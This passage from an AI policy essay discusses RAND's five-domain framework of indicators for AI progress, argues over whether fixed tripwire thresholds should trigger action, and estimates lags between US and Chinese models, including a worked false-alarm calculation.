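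Catch-up time depends on what rivals can build, while military trials depend on what an army can do with a model, so the two are less likely to share a cause. If both moved towards a decisive lead, that would be much stronger evidence than three more record scores, though a single very capable model could still affect both.

### RAND's indicators and the dispute over tripwires

The framework in Sarma and colleagues' 2026 report for RAND links five kinds of indicator to disputes among forecasters.

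| Domain | What to monitor | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Reasoning on problems unlike the training data | Whether current methods can produce genuine reasoning |
| Research automation | Share of AI research that AI does, and its part in finding new directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic utility | Productivity and depth of adoption | How far economic change trails capability |
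| Compute investment | Cost of training runs, and whether more compute still improves models | Whether returns to scale are diminishing |
| Sensitive capabilities | Results of national-security tests | Whether models can carry out operations as well as describe them |

The framework is useful for judging how fast AI is advancing, which is its main purpose. None of the five domains measures how long rivals take to catch up, so all of them could show rapid progress while several countries stayed level. The last domain comes closest to measuring conversion, but it doesn't test how well an army can use a model's abilities.

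The framework also shows how quickly a description of the frontier becomes outdated. In early 2026, it placed the best models well below experts on FrontierMath and described them as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own. By September, new models had exceeded both descriptions.

Sarma and colleagues advise against using the indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations, reached near-top scores on tests that their designers expected to last for years, and gained a mass market, and none of these events changed policy dramatically. Meaningful thresholds are hard to choose in advance, people disagree about their importance when AI crosses them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues therefore see the indicators mainly as a structure for continuing assessment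 and a shared vocabulary.

Yet it also recommends concrete triggers, such as those for long software projects and the automation of AI research. The two positions are compatible because these triggers prompt officials to reconsider their assumptions, whereas a tripwire commits them to a particular action. But both triggers proved hard to check within the year.

The best argument for fixing thresholds in advance is that people otherwise adjust them to suit what they already believe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better. Without an agreed figure, officials can disagree about whether an eight-month lead is dangerously small or overwhelming.

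Setting the method in advance helps for the same reason. CAISI chose its tests before it saw DeepSeek V4 Pro's results and found a lag of eight months, while the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report implied a lag of two months.

Choosing the rule in advance also limits false alarms. Suppose an analyst watches six independent indicators, and each has a 10% chance of looking alarming in any year of the diffusion case. At least one will look alarming in 47% of years, so an analyst who could choose afterwards which indicator counts could raise an alarm almost every other year. A rule that required any three of the six would give a false alarm in only 1.6% of years, though the rate would be higher if the indicators shared causes.

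If a threshold is published, a developer can train for the test or time its releases to stay on the side it prefers. Keeping the threshold secret would make this harder, but outsiders could no longer check whether officials had followed their own rule.

Past data can at least show how a proposed threshold would have performed. Suppose a government had decided that a lag of 8 months on cyber tasks would signal a decisive lead. AISI's figures for 2025 ranged from 6 to 10 months, so the lag could have reached the threshold that year, but it then narrowed to between 4 and 7 months. If reaching the threshold had led only to a review, the mistake would have taken up a few weeks of some analysts' time, whereas an automatic response could have been much harder to reverse.
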